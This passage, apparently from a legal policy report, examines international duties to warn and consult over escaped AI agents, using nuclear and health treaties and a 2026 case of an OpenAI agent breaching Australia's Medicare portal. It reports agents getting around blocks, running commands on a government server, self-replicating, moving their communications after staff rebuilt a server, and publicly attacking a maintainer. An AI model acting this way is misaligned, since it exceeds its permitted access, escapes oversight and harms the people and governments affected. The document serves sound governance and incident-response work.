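The convention's drafters assumed that the responsible state would know what was happening inside its plants. Russian forces have held the Zaporizhzhia plant in southeastern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, since March 4, 2022. The IAEA reported that month that the regular Ukrainian staff were still running it under the control of a Russian commander. In 2024 the head of Ukraine's nuclear regulator, Oleh Korikov, complained that Russia was blocking the plant's automatic radiation monitoring. He said this had virtually deprived Ukraine of the chance to carry out the convention, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNN.

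Novotná and Handrlica, in *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2024), argue that Russia would have to report an accident there first, because Article 1 covers facilities under a state's jurisdiction "or control" and the state in actual control can collect the information fastest. They apply the same reasoning to a separate agreement between Ukraine and Slovakia, under which Ukraine must report accidents on its territory. In their view, nobody can require Ukraine to report on a place it does not control.

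Treating Russia as the responsible state need not legitimize its occupation. In 1971, when South Africa was unlawfully occupying Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that a state answers to other states for what happens on territory it physically controls, whether or not it has any right to be there. Russia could hardly deny that it has control, since it told the IAEA so itself, as World Nuclear News reported in *Russia tells IAEA it controls area around Zaporozhe plant*.

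Novotná and Handrlica go slightly too far if they mean that Ukraine would have no duty at all. A state only has to send the data it has, so if Ukrainian instruments outside the plant detected a release, Ukraine should report it without waiting for Russia.

Even in peacetime, an AI company's activity is often under one country's jurisdiction while the people who control it are in another. An American company might test an agent on rented machines in Malaysia. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building, but the company's engineers in the United States have the logs and know what the agent was supposed to do. By Novotná and Handrlica's reasoning, the United States should give the first warning because it can get the facts fastest. Malaysia should add whatever it can see, such as unusual traffic leaving the data center.

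### Article 17 and the International Health Regulations

Article 17 of the ILC prevention articles covers all emergencies in a single sentence. It does not list what a warning must contain, although the commission reproduced the nuclear convention's list in a footnote as an example. Unlike that convention, Article 17 does not involve an international organization, so the state of origin has to find the right people in each country itself. The commission saw this difficulty and recommended national points of contact and early warning systems in its commentary on emergency planning, in the United Nations draft of June 2001.

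Health law is more precise about when to report. The International Health Regulations bind 197 parties and require them to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Officials decide whether to report by using a test in an annex. A single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox or SARS, always requires a report. For most other events, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
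2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when officials finish assessing the event, not when they discover it, and they may take up to 48 hours to assess an urgent one. A state could therefore follow the rules and report an urgent event 72 hours after discovering it, slightly longer than the Soviet Union took to announce the Chernobyl accident.

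The regulations are most useful when a government does not report an outbreak. After SARS, which China was slow to report in 2003, states agreed that the WHO could also act on unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or journalists. The WHO must ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. In the last days of 2019, the WHO learned from online reports of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It asked China about them on January 1, and Chinese officials provided information on January 3. The reply was late, but the WHO had been able to ask without waiting for China to report the outbreak. States must also report, as far as practicable, health risks outside their territory that they discover through infected travelers or contaminated goods, so the WHO does not depend only on the country where an outbreak began.

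An AI warning system limited to official reports would have missed the RubyGems incident, which outside researchers revealed. If an international body could have asked the United States about the incident and expected an answer within a day, the company's explanation would have reached other governments much sooner.

Amendments to the regulations took effect on September 19, 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". They also require each state to have a national authority that coordinates its work under the regulations, in addition to the office that exchanges messages with the WHO. The 24-hour deadline stays the same. Eleven states, including the United States, Canada and Germany, rejected the amendments and remain under the earlier text until they withdraw their rejections. Seven of them said they first needed their parliaments' approval.

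| | Early Notification Convention | ILC Article 17 | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Treaty | Draft article, binding only as far as custom contains the same rule | Binding regulations |
| Event to report | Nuclear accident that could be significant for another state | "Emergency", which the articles do not define | Event that may be an international health emergency, judged by the test |
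| Recipient | States at risk and the IAEA | States likely to be affected | WHO |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", then "promptly" | "Without delay" | 24 hours after assessment |
| If the state of origin is silent | No procedure | No procedure | WHO can follow up unofficial reports |

None of these rules sets a penalty for failing to notify. National AI laws have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Most of the provisions it examines name a recipient but leave the trigger or the deadline undefined, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence.

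### When an AI escape should always require a warning

The list of diseases that always require a report is the easiest part of the health regulations to adapt. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose three AI events that should trigger an international response even if nobody has been hurt yet: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, somebody copying a model's weights out of the company, and the developer losing control of a system. They argue that waiting for proof of harm makes no sense if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

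That reasoning applies well to uncontrolled AI activity that has spread abroad, because the company and the victim each see only part of what is happening. Gomez and colleagues also leave intent out of the test, which helps because investigators can rarely establish intent at the start.

When applied to ten incidents, a framework that includes loss of control among its triggers called for a full international response to five, an alert for two and no international response to three. One of the two alerts concerned a coding agent that researched a software maintainer who had rejected its work, then attacked the maintainer publicly. Nobody had identified the model or its operator. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an operator has lost control or ordered the behavior, and this is a real weakness in using loss of control as a trigger. Ten incidents are too few to show how often the trigger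 would raise false alarms.

### The nuclear data list translated into an AI warning

Most of the eight items in the nuclear convention's Article 5 have a reasonable AI counterpart.

| Nuclear data | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | Time of the escape, known server addresses and countries, and the type of activity, such as a break-in or self-replication |
| Facility or activity involved | Developer, operator, model and version, and the task the agent was performing |
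| Cause and likely development | How the agent got out, what it was trying to achieve, and whether it is still spreading |
| Characteristics of the release | Accounts, passwords and data it has access to, whether it carries its own weights, and the hardware a copy needs |
| Weather and water conditions | No close counterpart |
| Results of monitoring | Signs for recognizing it, such as file fingerprints, account names and patterns in network traffic |
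| Protective measures outside the plant | Steps taken, such as switching off servers, canceling passwords and repairing the flaw the agent used |
| Predicted behavior of the release | Likely targets, speed of copying, and expected reaction to attempts to stop it |

The most useful part of a warning is probably the list of signs that identify the agent, such as server addresses and account names. A radiation detector reacts to material from any country, as the gate alarms at Forsmark did, but no similar device detects escaped AI agents. A hospital that receives the list can search its logs in minutes, while one without it would hardly know what to search for. The signs go out of date quickly because an agent can change servers or create new accounts, so an AI warning needs more frequent updates than a nuclear one.

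A warning should also name both the model and the operator, because an agent may install another company's model, as Claude and GPT models did with Qwen in Air and colleagues' experiment. In a real escape, Qwen's developer could describe the model but would know nothing about the break-in. The company running the original agent would have the logs.

A first message can be short. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at a South Korean company and copies itself abroad. South Korea might send this within an hour of finding out:

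> An AI agent escaped from a test at [company], Seoul, at about 02:10 UTC today. It is a version of [model], carries its own weights and runs on one graphics card. We know of two copies in South Korea, one in Vietnam and one in Finland. There may be others. It enters through a flaw in [software] and uses stolen administrator passwords. Server addresses and file fingerprints are attached. We have switched off both copies in South Korea. We do not yet know how it got out or what it will do next. We will send the next update by 06:00 UTC, or sooner if it spreads. You can reach us on [number] at any hour.

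This warning already contains more useful information than the Soviet announcement did. In it, the government admits what it does not know, and recipients can act on the warning before anyone understands the cause. A government may hesitate to describe the flaw in case criminals use it, but it could still send the addresses and fingerprints.

The warning should not travel through a system that the agent may have entered. Unlike a radioactive cloud, an agent with access to a ministry's email might read the warning and move before anyone can act. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board after staff rebuilt the server they had been using, so an escaped agent may not stay in one place. Points of contact need a telephone line or a separate network for these warnings.

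### Why nobody can forecast the path of an AI agent

The weather data in the nuclear list has no good AI equivalent. Wind carries a radioactive cloud through one country after another, and meteorologists can predict roughly where it will go. The cloud also thins out and decays. Iodine-131, the main radioactive substance in the air over Sweden, loses half its radioactivity in about eight days. A copy of an AI agent can go from Finland to India without running in any country in between, and it works as well as the original. An estimate of how many machines have the flaw that the agent exploits would be the nearest thing to a forecast, but it would not predict which of those machines the agent will reach.

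The phrase "states likely to be affected" is therefore hard to apply. A government could sensibly first warn the countries where it knows of copies of the AI or stolen passwords, then send a general notice to all states. *Corfu Channel* suggests that a state that discovers the danger with very little time left may be excused for not warning everyone, but not for failing to warn those in immediate danger.

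Sweden also used the wind to trace the cloud back to a handful of Soviet sites in about three hours. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not trace its intruder. An agent can hide behind hijacked machines in several countries, so a government that kept quiet about an escape would be more likely to go unnoticed than the Soviet Union was. Other states would therefore depend more on its warning.

### Who must warn once copies run in several countries

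In the South Korean example, Vietnam and Finland also become states of origin, and each of the three governments may assume that another has already given the warning. Giving one state the main responsibility for warnings is an easy way to avoid this. The best choice is usually the state whose company was running the agent, because its government can demand the logs and question the engineers. Here, South Korea would send the first message and the updates to everyone.

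Finland would still report what it found on the Finnish server, since only Finland can order a company there to hand over the server's records. If it had not seen a warning from South Korea, it should send its own even at the risk of duplication, because two governments waiting for each other could cause much more confusion than two warnings about the same agent.

If nobody knows where the agent came from, the first state to find a copy should warn the others, and it can leave the developer and the cause blank in its warning. Germany might find an agent on a German server and not know who built it, but the file fingerprints would still help France look for copies and might help the agent's developer recognize it.

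### What a delay would cost if copies doubled every 12 hours

Suppose one copy is running when a government learns of an escape, every copy keeps working, and the number of copies doubles every 12 hours. These figures are invented. After *t* hours, there are 2 to the power of *t*/12 copies.

| Delay | Doublings | Copies | A real delay of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 | 4 | The WHO reporting deadline, counted from the end of the assessment |
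| 68 hours | 5.7 | About 50 | The Soviet silence about Chernobyl |
| 9 days | 18 | 262,144 | From July 12, when OpenAI's agents were on Hugging Face's servers, to OpenAI's notice on July 21 |

After 24 hours, one official could telephone the operator of every machine involved. After 68 hours, making those calls would take a team, and the copies could be in dozens of countries. After nine days, only automatic tools could find and remove the copies, and a list of server addresses would be out of date before anyone finished reading it. As long as the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, sending the warning 12 hours earlier means half as many are running when it arrives.

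The true pace could be faster or slower. In Air and colleagues' chain of copies, each step took about 54 minutes on average. If every copy had kept that pace, the number of copies would have doubled far more often than every 12 hours. But the targets in that test had no defenses, and many attempts would fail against targets with ordinary defenses.

Growth would also slow as the agent ran out of suitable machines. At California's ordinary 15-day reporting deadline, the formula gives more than a billion copies, which is absurd for a program that needs a powerful processor. If only 10,000 reachable machines had the right hardware and the right flaw, the doubling would stop within a week. It would slow before that, since copies would increasingly attack machines that already held a copy. Meanwhile, companies would repair the flaw, cloud providers would notice unpaid bills or unusual activity,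 and some copies would crash.

The Slammer worm, a self-copying program, spread across the internet in January 2003. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within about ten minutes the worm had reached most of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000, and its growth had slowed because the copies were clogging the networks. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, whereas an AI agent that copies its own weights usually has to transfer several gigabytes each time, which takes longer and is easier to notice.

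These limits matter least at the start, when there are still plenty of unprotected machines and few people are looking. The figures for 24 and 68 hours are therefore more realistic than the one for nine days. A government will not know the doubling time when it discovers an escape. Measuring it would require watching the agent copy itself several times, so the government should send the first message before trying to measure it.

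## The 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal as a test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It is the best-documented case so far of uncontrolled AI activity in one country reaching another country's government systems. The Australian government has since given parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, so the Australian side is unusually well known. Whether the United States owed Australia a warning depends mostly on what American officials knew, and much less of that is public.

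### From the breach to the announcement in New York

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the documents given to parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal that belongs to the agency Services Australia. When the portal blocked its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks.

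| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. (June 18 in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff first see the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
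| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York, where it is still September 23 |

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched the records of billions of old agent runs and discovered the Medicare portal breach. After recording it, the company waited four more weeks to tell Australia. It then wrote to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia has a security operations center that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox only in a "daily sweep", and nobody noticed the email on the day it arrived.

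The government's technical experts heard about the email four days before the Prime Minister's office did. They work at the Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

### What the agent accessed

OpenAI said in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of the internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

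Albanese gave broadly the same account in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). He said the agent accessed public and non-public files on a portal that holds non-sensitive statistics, and there was no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the data were aggregated statistics. Marles also said the system had "not been in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with the agent running instructions on the server and writing a file to it.

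What happened to other government systems is less clear. On the day of the announcement, Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three more might be compromised. By early October OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). OpenAI said its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", which could cover anything from a break-in to an unwanted search. The Medicare portal is therefore the best test case for the law.

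### Was the United States the state of origin?

The United States almost certainly had jurisdiction, because OpenAI is an American company, its staff set the task, and American authorities could order it to hand over the logs. If the model ran on machines in another country, that country would share jurisdiction, but the United States could still have obtained the facts fastest.

This does not make the United States responsible for the break-in itself. Cory Alpert, a former White House official, notes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nobody has suggested Washington ordered it, and that OpenAI does not seem to have done so either. Any claim against the United States would have to be about its government's own failures.

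### Did any American authority know before Australia?

Nothing on the public record shows that a US federal agency knew of the breach in time to warn Australia. Whether the United States had a duty to warn depends on whether one did, because a company's knowledge does not normally count as its government's. If a federal agency learned of the breach on August 12, the United States said nothing for four weeks about an intrusion into an ally's government server. If American officials first heard of it from Albanese, they had nothing new to tell Australia, and no duty to warn arose, however badly OpenAI had behaved.

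Congress was in contact with OpenAI during those months. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*), but OpenAI had probably not found the Medicare breach by then. House Democrats also sent the company a letter with 23 questions and asked for answers by August 24 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, so a full reply could have mentioned it more than two weeks before Australia received the email, though there is no public sign that OpenAI mentioned it.

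Even if it had, it would be hard to argue that the United States knew. International law treats a legislature as an organ of the state, but a few opposition members who ask questions are not acting on the legislature's behalf. A report to a federal security agency would be much better evidence, but no federal law clearly required one.

Australia's best argument would be that the United States should have known about the Medicare breach. After July 21, it was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. A careful government would have asked what else they had broken into and whether any of the victims were abroad. If American officials had asked and insisted on updates, they could have learned about the Medicare breach in mid-August.

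This is a fair criticism, but it concerns a lack of vigilance more than a failure to warn. The United States also does not accept due diligence as a general obligation. Australia's own published position on cyberspace would not help much either, since it says a state should take reasonable steps when it is "aware" of a wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to end it.

### Was the harm serious enough?

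Under most of the possible rules, the breach probably did not trigger a duty to notify, consult or cooperate. The ILC prevention articles cover only harm with physical consequences, and copying statistics has none. The breach also fell far short of the Tallinn Manual's threshold of "serious adverse consequences". Australia would have a stronger claim under the territory principle, because the server belonged to its government. On the French and African Union view of sovereignty, the unauthorized access was enough to violate Australia's rights. On a narrower view, Australia would have to show interference with a government function, but the portal seems to have kept working normally.

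The harm was harder to judge in August. An American official could have learned from OpenAI's logs only that an agent had run instructions on a server belonging to Services Australia, the agency that handles Medicare. Only Services Australia could check whether that server was connected to patient records. Unlike with the ruthenium cloud, the affected state was best able to judge the danger. This is a good practical reason to warn that state before anyone knows how serious an intrusion is, although no existing rule clearly requires a warning on that basis.

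The flaw also remained a danger after the agent left. Services Australia's testers confirmed in mid-September that it existed, so it had apparently been open since June, and criminals could have used it at any time. A warning in August would have let the agency close it a month earlier.

It is less obvious that this part of the danger came from the United States. The flaw was in an Australian server, and an American company knew about it. If the American government had known too, it would have been much like a bystander, whose duty to warn has a weaker basis in law. But the agent found the flaw by breaking in, so Australia could argue that OpenAI's knowledge came from the intrusion and that the flaw and the intrusion should be treated together. That seems the better view, since a warning about the break-in would make little sense without a description of the flaw.

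### Could OpenAI's email satisfy a duty owed by a state?

A duty between states falls on the government, and a company does not fulfil it by sending an email on its own initiative. A government could still use a company as its messenger. Article 17 of the prevention articles requires the state of origin to use the fastest means it has, and in August the fastest means might well have been a call from OpenAI to Canberra. The government would then have to make sure that the company sent the message and that the right people received it. There is no evidence that any American official asked OpenAI to write to Australia.

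The email would still have limited any claim against the United States, because American silence could do little further damage once Australia had the information. The relevant period therefore runs from August 12 to September 10.

The email's content was reasonably good as a warning. It described the flaw and what the model had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The address and the timing were much worse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). The Early Notification Convention follows the same principle.

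### Did the delay inside the Australian government matter?

Services Australia is part of the state, so Australia probably received the notice on September 10, when the email reached an address that the agency had set up for such reports. The Prime Minister did not know for another nine days, but that does not change the date of receipt.

The slow handling in Canberra does not excuse anyone for the four weeks before the email, but it could affect compensation. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that negligently contributes to its own injury may recover less. If criminals had used the flaw to get into the server on September 13, while the agency's staff were away for the weekend, Australia would have struggled to blame the United States for all of the damage, because it had known about the flaw for three days.

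Contacting the right office would have solved most of this problem. If OpenAI had telephoned the Cyber Security Centre, the experts who eventually investigated could have started work on September 10. Companies need a known point of contact as much as foreign governments do, and a public inbox does not serve that purpose well.

### How Australia complained and OpenAI apologized

Albanese complained to the company, telephoning Altman to express "extreme concern" and objecting to the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He also promised urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offense and whether to involve the federal police, which are questions of Australian law. No protest to Washington appears to have become public. Ministers called the delay unacceptable but, in their main public statements, did not describe it as a breach of international law by the United States.

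The official review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), had a similar focus. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cover the notification and information-sharing obligations of AI firms. They mention other countries only in connection with Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". That phrase suggests the government thought states had yet to agree on international reporting rules.

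OpenAI apologized in late September and announced a task force for Australia, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. On October 6 Kwon apologized again, in person, to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to Pearlman, Kwon promised the company would notify victims immediately, send regular updates, monitor training more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that Anthropic had found no unauthorized access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

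### The inquiries and the planned laws

Australia first dealt with its own weaknesses. Within a week of the announcement, it ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

On November 10 the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but kept the report itself secret. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving agents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The recommendation creates no reporting duty yet and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

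The government wants a dedicated AI regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not "rapidly" report cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is also considering a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The legislation is due in 2027. At the press conference, Albanese did not directly answer a question about whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

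A reporting law of this kind would let Australia get its warning directly from the company, without waiting for Washington to find out. This should work fairly well for a rich country where AI companies want customers and data centers. A small country without that leverage would still depend on the state of origin for warnings. The law would also give Australia duties it can currently avoid. If a laboratory in Melbourne told the new regulator that one of its agents had broken into a hospital in Fiji, the Australian government could no longer claim it did not know.

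### Why silence about a legal duty is weak evidence

The Medicare case adds very little to the state practice needed to establish a customary duty to warn. The United States apparently gave no warning, but that counts against a duty only if the United States knew there was something to warn about. Even then, the reason for its silence would matter. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors over collisions at sea and therefore had no right to do so. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, replied that holding back is evidence of custom only if states do so because they feel legally bound to.

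Australia's silence is slightly more informative, because Australia clearly knew what had happened and was angry about it. If it believed the United States had owed it a warning, this was an obvious occasion to say so. Canada made that kind of complaint after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell on its territory.

But the International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react is evidence of what a state thinks the law is only if the circumstances called for a reaction, and here they may not have. If the US government knew nothing, it had broken no duty to warn, and Australia had no reason to accuse it. Australia may also have held back because the United States is its most important ally, because the damage was small, or because OpenAI had the logs that investigators needed. Or it may have raised the matter privately, or preferred not to endorse a duty that would one day bind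 it as well.

Australia's anger doesn't show support for a legal duty either. Albanese complained that a company had behaved badly, and a government can hold that view without believing that international law required another government to step in. A diplomatic note in which Australia claimed a right to a warning, or an American reply that accepted or denied one, would be stronger evidence. A record showing that an American agency knew in August would also change the case considerably, because Australia would then have to decide whether to call the silence unlawful.

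## Consulting affected states once the warning is given

After a warning, the state of origin usually still controls the decisions that matter most to other countries, such as whether to switch off a server or let a company restart its tests. Consultation gives affected states a chance to influence those decisions. Most of the rules on consultation come from disputes over rivers, where governments had months or years to talk, so only some of the rules suit an AI agent that can reach another country within an hour.

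### Why Spain had no veto over Lake Lanoux

Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, drains into the river Carol, which flows into Spain, where farmers use the water for irrigation. France planned to dam the lake, divert its water to the other side of the mountains to generate electricity, and return an equal amount to the Carol through a tunnel. Spain argued that France needed Spanish agreement first. A five-member arbitral tribunal ruled for France in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957).

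The arbitrators reasoned that if France had needed Spain's consent, Spain could have vetoed the project, on France's own territory, for any reason. They would have accepted such a severe restriction only on clear evidence, and they found none in the two countries' 1866 border treaty or in customary international law.

But France had to consider all the Spanish interests at stake, including those not protected by a legal right, and satisfy them as far as its own interests allowed. The tribunal gave examples of bad faith: breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally, ignoring agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

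France met this standard largely because it had changed its plans. It first offered only compensation, then agreed to return some of the water, and in 1954 agreed to return all of it. In 1956 it also offered to time the flow to suit Spanish farmers and to keep a reserve for dry years. Spain preferred other designs, but France was free to choose its own.

The tribunal also held that France could not avoid its obligations by assuring Spain that the works would do no harm, because a state that may suffer the effects is the judge of its own interests. By the same reasoning, a government could not refuse to discuss an escaped AI agent just because its experts thought the agent harmless. But the tribunal was interpreting a treaty that already required notice, so this part of the award is weaker evidence of a general rule.

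### Why Uruguay should have waited

The Uruguay River forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, a country planning a major project had to inform a joint river commission. If the project might cause significant damage, the other country had 180 days to respond, and if it objected, the two had another 180 days to negotiate. Uruguay authorized one pulp mill in October 2003 and another in February 2005 without properly informing the commission, and sent Argentina the environmental assessments only afterwards.

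In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. The court held that a state must give notice before it makes its decision, while the other state can still help check the assessment and propose changes. It also held that Uruguay had no right to authorize or build the mills during the negotiations. The court treated laying foundations as part of construction, rejecting Uruguay's argument that this was only preparatory work.

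Argentina gained little from the ruling. The court found that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river, and it considered its finding on procedure a sufficient remedy. According to Payne (2010), one of the mills had been making pulp since November 2007, and the court let it continue. A government that expects the same outcome may decide that skipping consultation is worth the embarrassment.

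Uruguay also argued that the commission already knew about the mills from the companies. The International Court of Justice replied that their information could not replace what Uruguay itself had to provide. The court was applying a particular treaty clause, but its reasoning suggests that OpenAI's contacts with Australia would not count as consultation by the United States.

### Why consultation depends on a risk assessment

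The connection between consultation and risk assessment comes from the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road* (2015), which decided two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Both countries accepted that customary law sometimes requires consultation. The court set out when it does:

1. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm.
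2. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other state in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk.

Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, and Costa Rica feared that this would take water from another river and damage its wetlands. Experts for both countries agreed that the dredging would not significantly affect the flow. The International Court of Justice therefore held that Nicaragua did not have to carry out an assessment, notify Costa Rica or consult it. Judge John Dugard disagreed in a separate opinion. He thought Nicaragua should have carried out an assessment and consulted Costa Rica.

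In the other dispute, Costa Rica had built a road along the river. The International Court of Justice (2015) held that Costa Rica should have assessed the risk first, although sediment from the road turned out to be at most 2 percent of the river's total load. Because there had been no assessment, the court declined to examine whether Costa Rica should also have consulted Nicaragua.

This result is awkward because a state that skips the assessment may be found to have broken one duty instead of two. Under the same approach, a government could avoid a ruling on consultation by never assessing how an AI agent might escape control. The *Lake Lanoux* tribunal's approach was better, since it let the affected state insist on notice if the other state did not offer it.

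The *Silala* judgment of 2022 confirmed that the duty depends on risk. Chile complained that Bolivia had not consulted it about several projects near the Silala river, including a fish farm and ten small houses. The court held that customary law requires countries sharing a river to notify and consult each other about planned activities that carry a risk of significant harm. Chile had not alleged such a risk, so the court rejected this complaint. The court also refused to treat as custom a broader treaty rule that requires states to exchange information about the possible effects of all planned measures. A government would therefore not have to consult other countries about routine AI tests, even if they wanted to know about them.

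### What Articles 8 to 13 require

The ILC prevention articles contain a fuller procedure. If they covered software, they would apply to a risky test of AI agents roughly as follows:

| Article | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Notify states at risk, send them the assessment, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding on authorization | South Korea tells Vietnam how an agent might escape from a planned test |
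| 9 | Consult at the request of any state concerned, on an agreed timetable | Vietnam asks for the agent to have no internet access |
| 10 | Balance the interests of both sides | They discuss whether a closed network would make the test useless |
| 11 | A state that received no notice may ask for an assessment and consultation | Vietnam reads about the test in the news and writes to South Korea |
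| 12 | Exchange relevant information while the activity continues | South Korea reports that an agent has tried to get out |
| 13 | Inform the public likely to be affected and find out its views | Hospitals learn of the test and can comment |

Under Article 9, South Korea may go ahead if the talks fail, but must still take Vietnam's interests into account. The International Law Commission included this rule because an affected state can act in bad faith too, for example by dragging out the talks to block a project.

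Article 10 lists factors for the two sides to weigh, without ranking them. They include the degree of risk, the ways to reduce it or repair the harm, the activity's benefits, the cost of prevention, and whether the work could be done elsewhere or by other means. The affected state's own standards also matter, so Vietnam's objection would be less convincing if it let its own laboratories run the same test without precautions. An affected state that wants extra protection may have to help pay for it.

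If the articles had been binding and covered software, Article 11 would have been the most useful to Australia after the Medicare breach. A state that invokes it needs reasonable grounds and a documented explanation, and the breach would have provided both. The United States would have had to assess the risk from OpenAI's tests or explain why it was not required to notify Australia. If Australia was not satisfied, it could have demanded prompt consultations. During those talks, it could have asked the United States to arrange feasible safeguards and, where appropriate, suspend the tests for a reasonable period.

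There is less evidence in customary law for a right to a suspension, which is close to a temporary veto, than for the duty to consult. Uruguay had to wait because a treaty required it, and the Arbitral Tribunal in *Lake Lanoux* thought that a state does not have to suspend its activities during a dispute unless it has agreed to.

Article 12 requires both states to share information. South Korea would normally know more about the agent, but Vietnam would also have to share anything it found that might help prevent further harm. The duty can continue after the activity ends if it leaves something dangerous behind. The commission's example was nuclear waste, and a dormant copy of an agent on a forgotten server would be a reasonable AI equivalent.

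### Which rules still apply in an emergency

The commission wrote these articles mainly for the period before harm occurs. But when an agent has broken into one hospital and is spreading, states can still prevent harm to the next. The commentary on Article 9 allows consultation while an activity is under way, and Article 12 requires states to pass on information quickly enough for others to act on it.

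The six-month reply period makes no sense in an emergency, and neither does waiting for a formal assessment. The court required an assessment in 2015 to find out whether a project was dangerous, but a government already knows there is danger if copies of an AI system are attacking hospitals.

Article 6 of the Early Notification Convention is the closest treaty rule for an accident in progress. When an affected state asks for more information or for consultations to limit the radiological consequences on its territory, the state that reported the nuclear accident must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. The article sets no deadline in hours because the people who know the answers may be busy dealing with the reactor.

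The article has two weaknesses that an AI treaty should avoid. It applies to a state "providing information" under the convention, so a government that never reported the accident could argue it has no duty to answer questions. It also covers only consequences inside the country that asks. Under a similar AI rule, Vietnam could ask how to find copies on its own servers but would have no clear right to discuss whether the South Korean company should restart its tests. The ILC articles are better on that point because they cover the activity itself.

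### When a government may act first

Consultation can be slow. France and Spain first exchanged views about Lake Lanoux in 1917, forty years before the arbitral award. An AI agent may copy itself abroad within hours, so a government that waited for its neighbors' views before disconnecting a copy could make the damage much worse.

Article 19 of the 1997 Watercourses Convention deals with a similar problem. It allows a state to carry out a planned measure immediately when the measure is of the utmost urgency to protect public health, public safety or equally important interests. The state must formally declare the urgency to the other states without delay, send them the relevant information, and promptly consult them if they ask. The convention covers only rivers and similar waters, and the ILC prevention articles have no similar clause for urgent measures. But acting first and consulting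 afterwards suits an AI escape well, since all the states likely to be affected want somebody to stop the agent.

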